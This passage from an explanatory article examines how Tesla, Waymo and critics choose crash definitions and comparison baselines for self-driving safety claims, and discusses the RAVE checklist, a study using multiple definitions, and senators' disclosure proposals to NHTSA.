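The hardest problem is that the people choosing the definitions have an interest in the result. Tesla's baseline, its five-second window and its comparison with older cars all make FSD look better. Tesla also says its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", which leaves the company to decide which collisions qualify. At FSD's North American rate, only 0.15 major collisions would be expected over that distance, so having none shows very little. Critics have interests too, and a headline writer who can choose between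 3.5 and nine times worse will often use the higher figure.

A convenient choice is often hard to tell from a justified one. In June 2025 Waymo narrowed its main page to the most severe crash outcomes. Records of human drivers' crashes are most complete for those outcomes, which is a good reason to focus on them, but the change also removed minor bumps from the page. Waymo still offers some comparisons of minor crashes as downloads.

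Reporting results under several definitions makes the motives for choosing any one of them matter less. If Tesla published its collision rates with windows of 5 and 30 seconds, and with air bag crashes on both sides of the comparison, readers could see how much each choice contributed. Jang took this approach and accepted only differences that held under every definition. Under that rule, a real difference may fail one badly designed test and go unreported, so a study should also publish the differences that fail.

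### Attempts at a common standard

The RAVE checklist, the planned international standard, calls for both sides of a comparison to count the same outcome, which would rule out comparing Tesla's air bag crashes with everyone else's tow-aways. It would not specify which outcome companies should report most prominently, or how many seconds after a takeover a crash should still be attributed to the system.

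Jang's study suggests another way to classify robotaxi crashes, using the categories that federal researchers already use for crashes of human-driven cars. Where separate fields in the reports allowed a check, the language model's crash type matched them 74% of the time. That is too low for official statistics, but companies could choose the category themselves when they file a report, and an independent coder could check a sample.

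The senators asked NHTSA to have companies also report their mileage, fleet size and road types, along with traffic violations, sudden stops and obstruction of emergency crews. They want companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA does not currently require anyone to verify these claims. Disclosure would expose a mismatch like Tesla's but not prevent it, because the senators did not propose a shared definition of a crash for companies to use in their claims.
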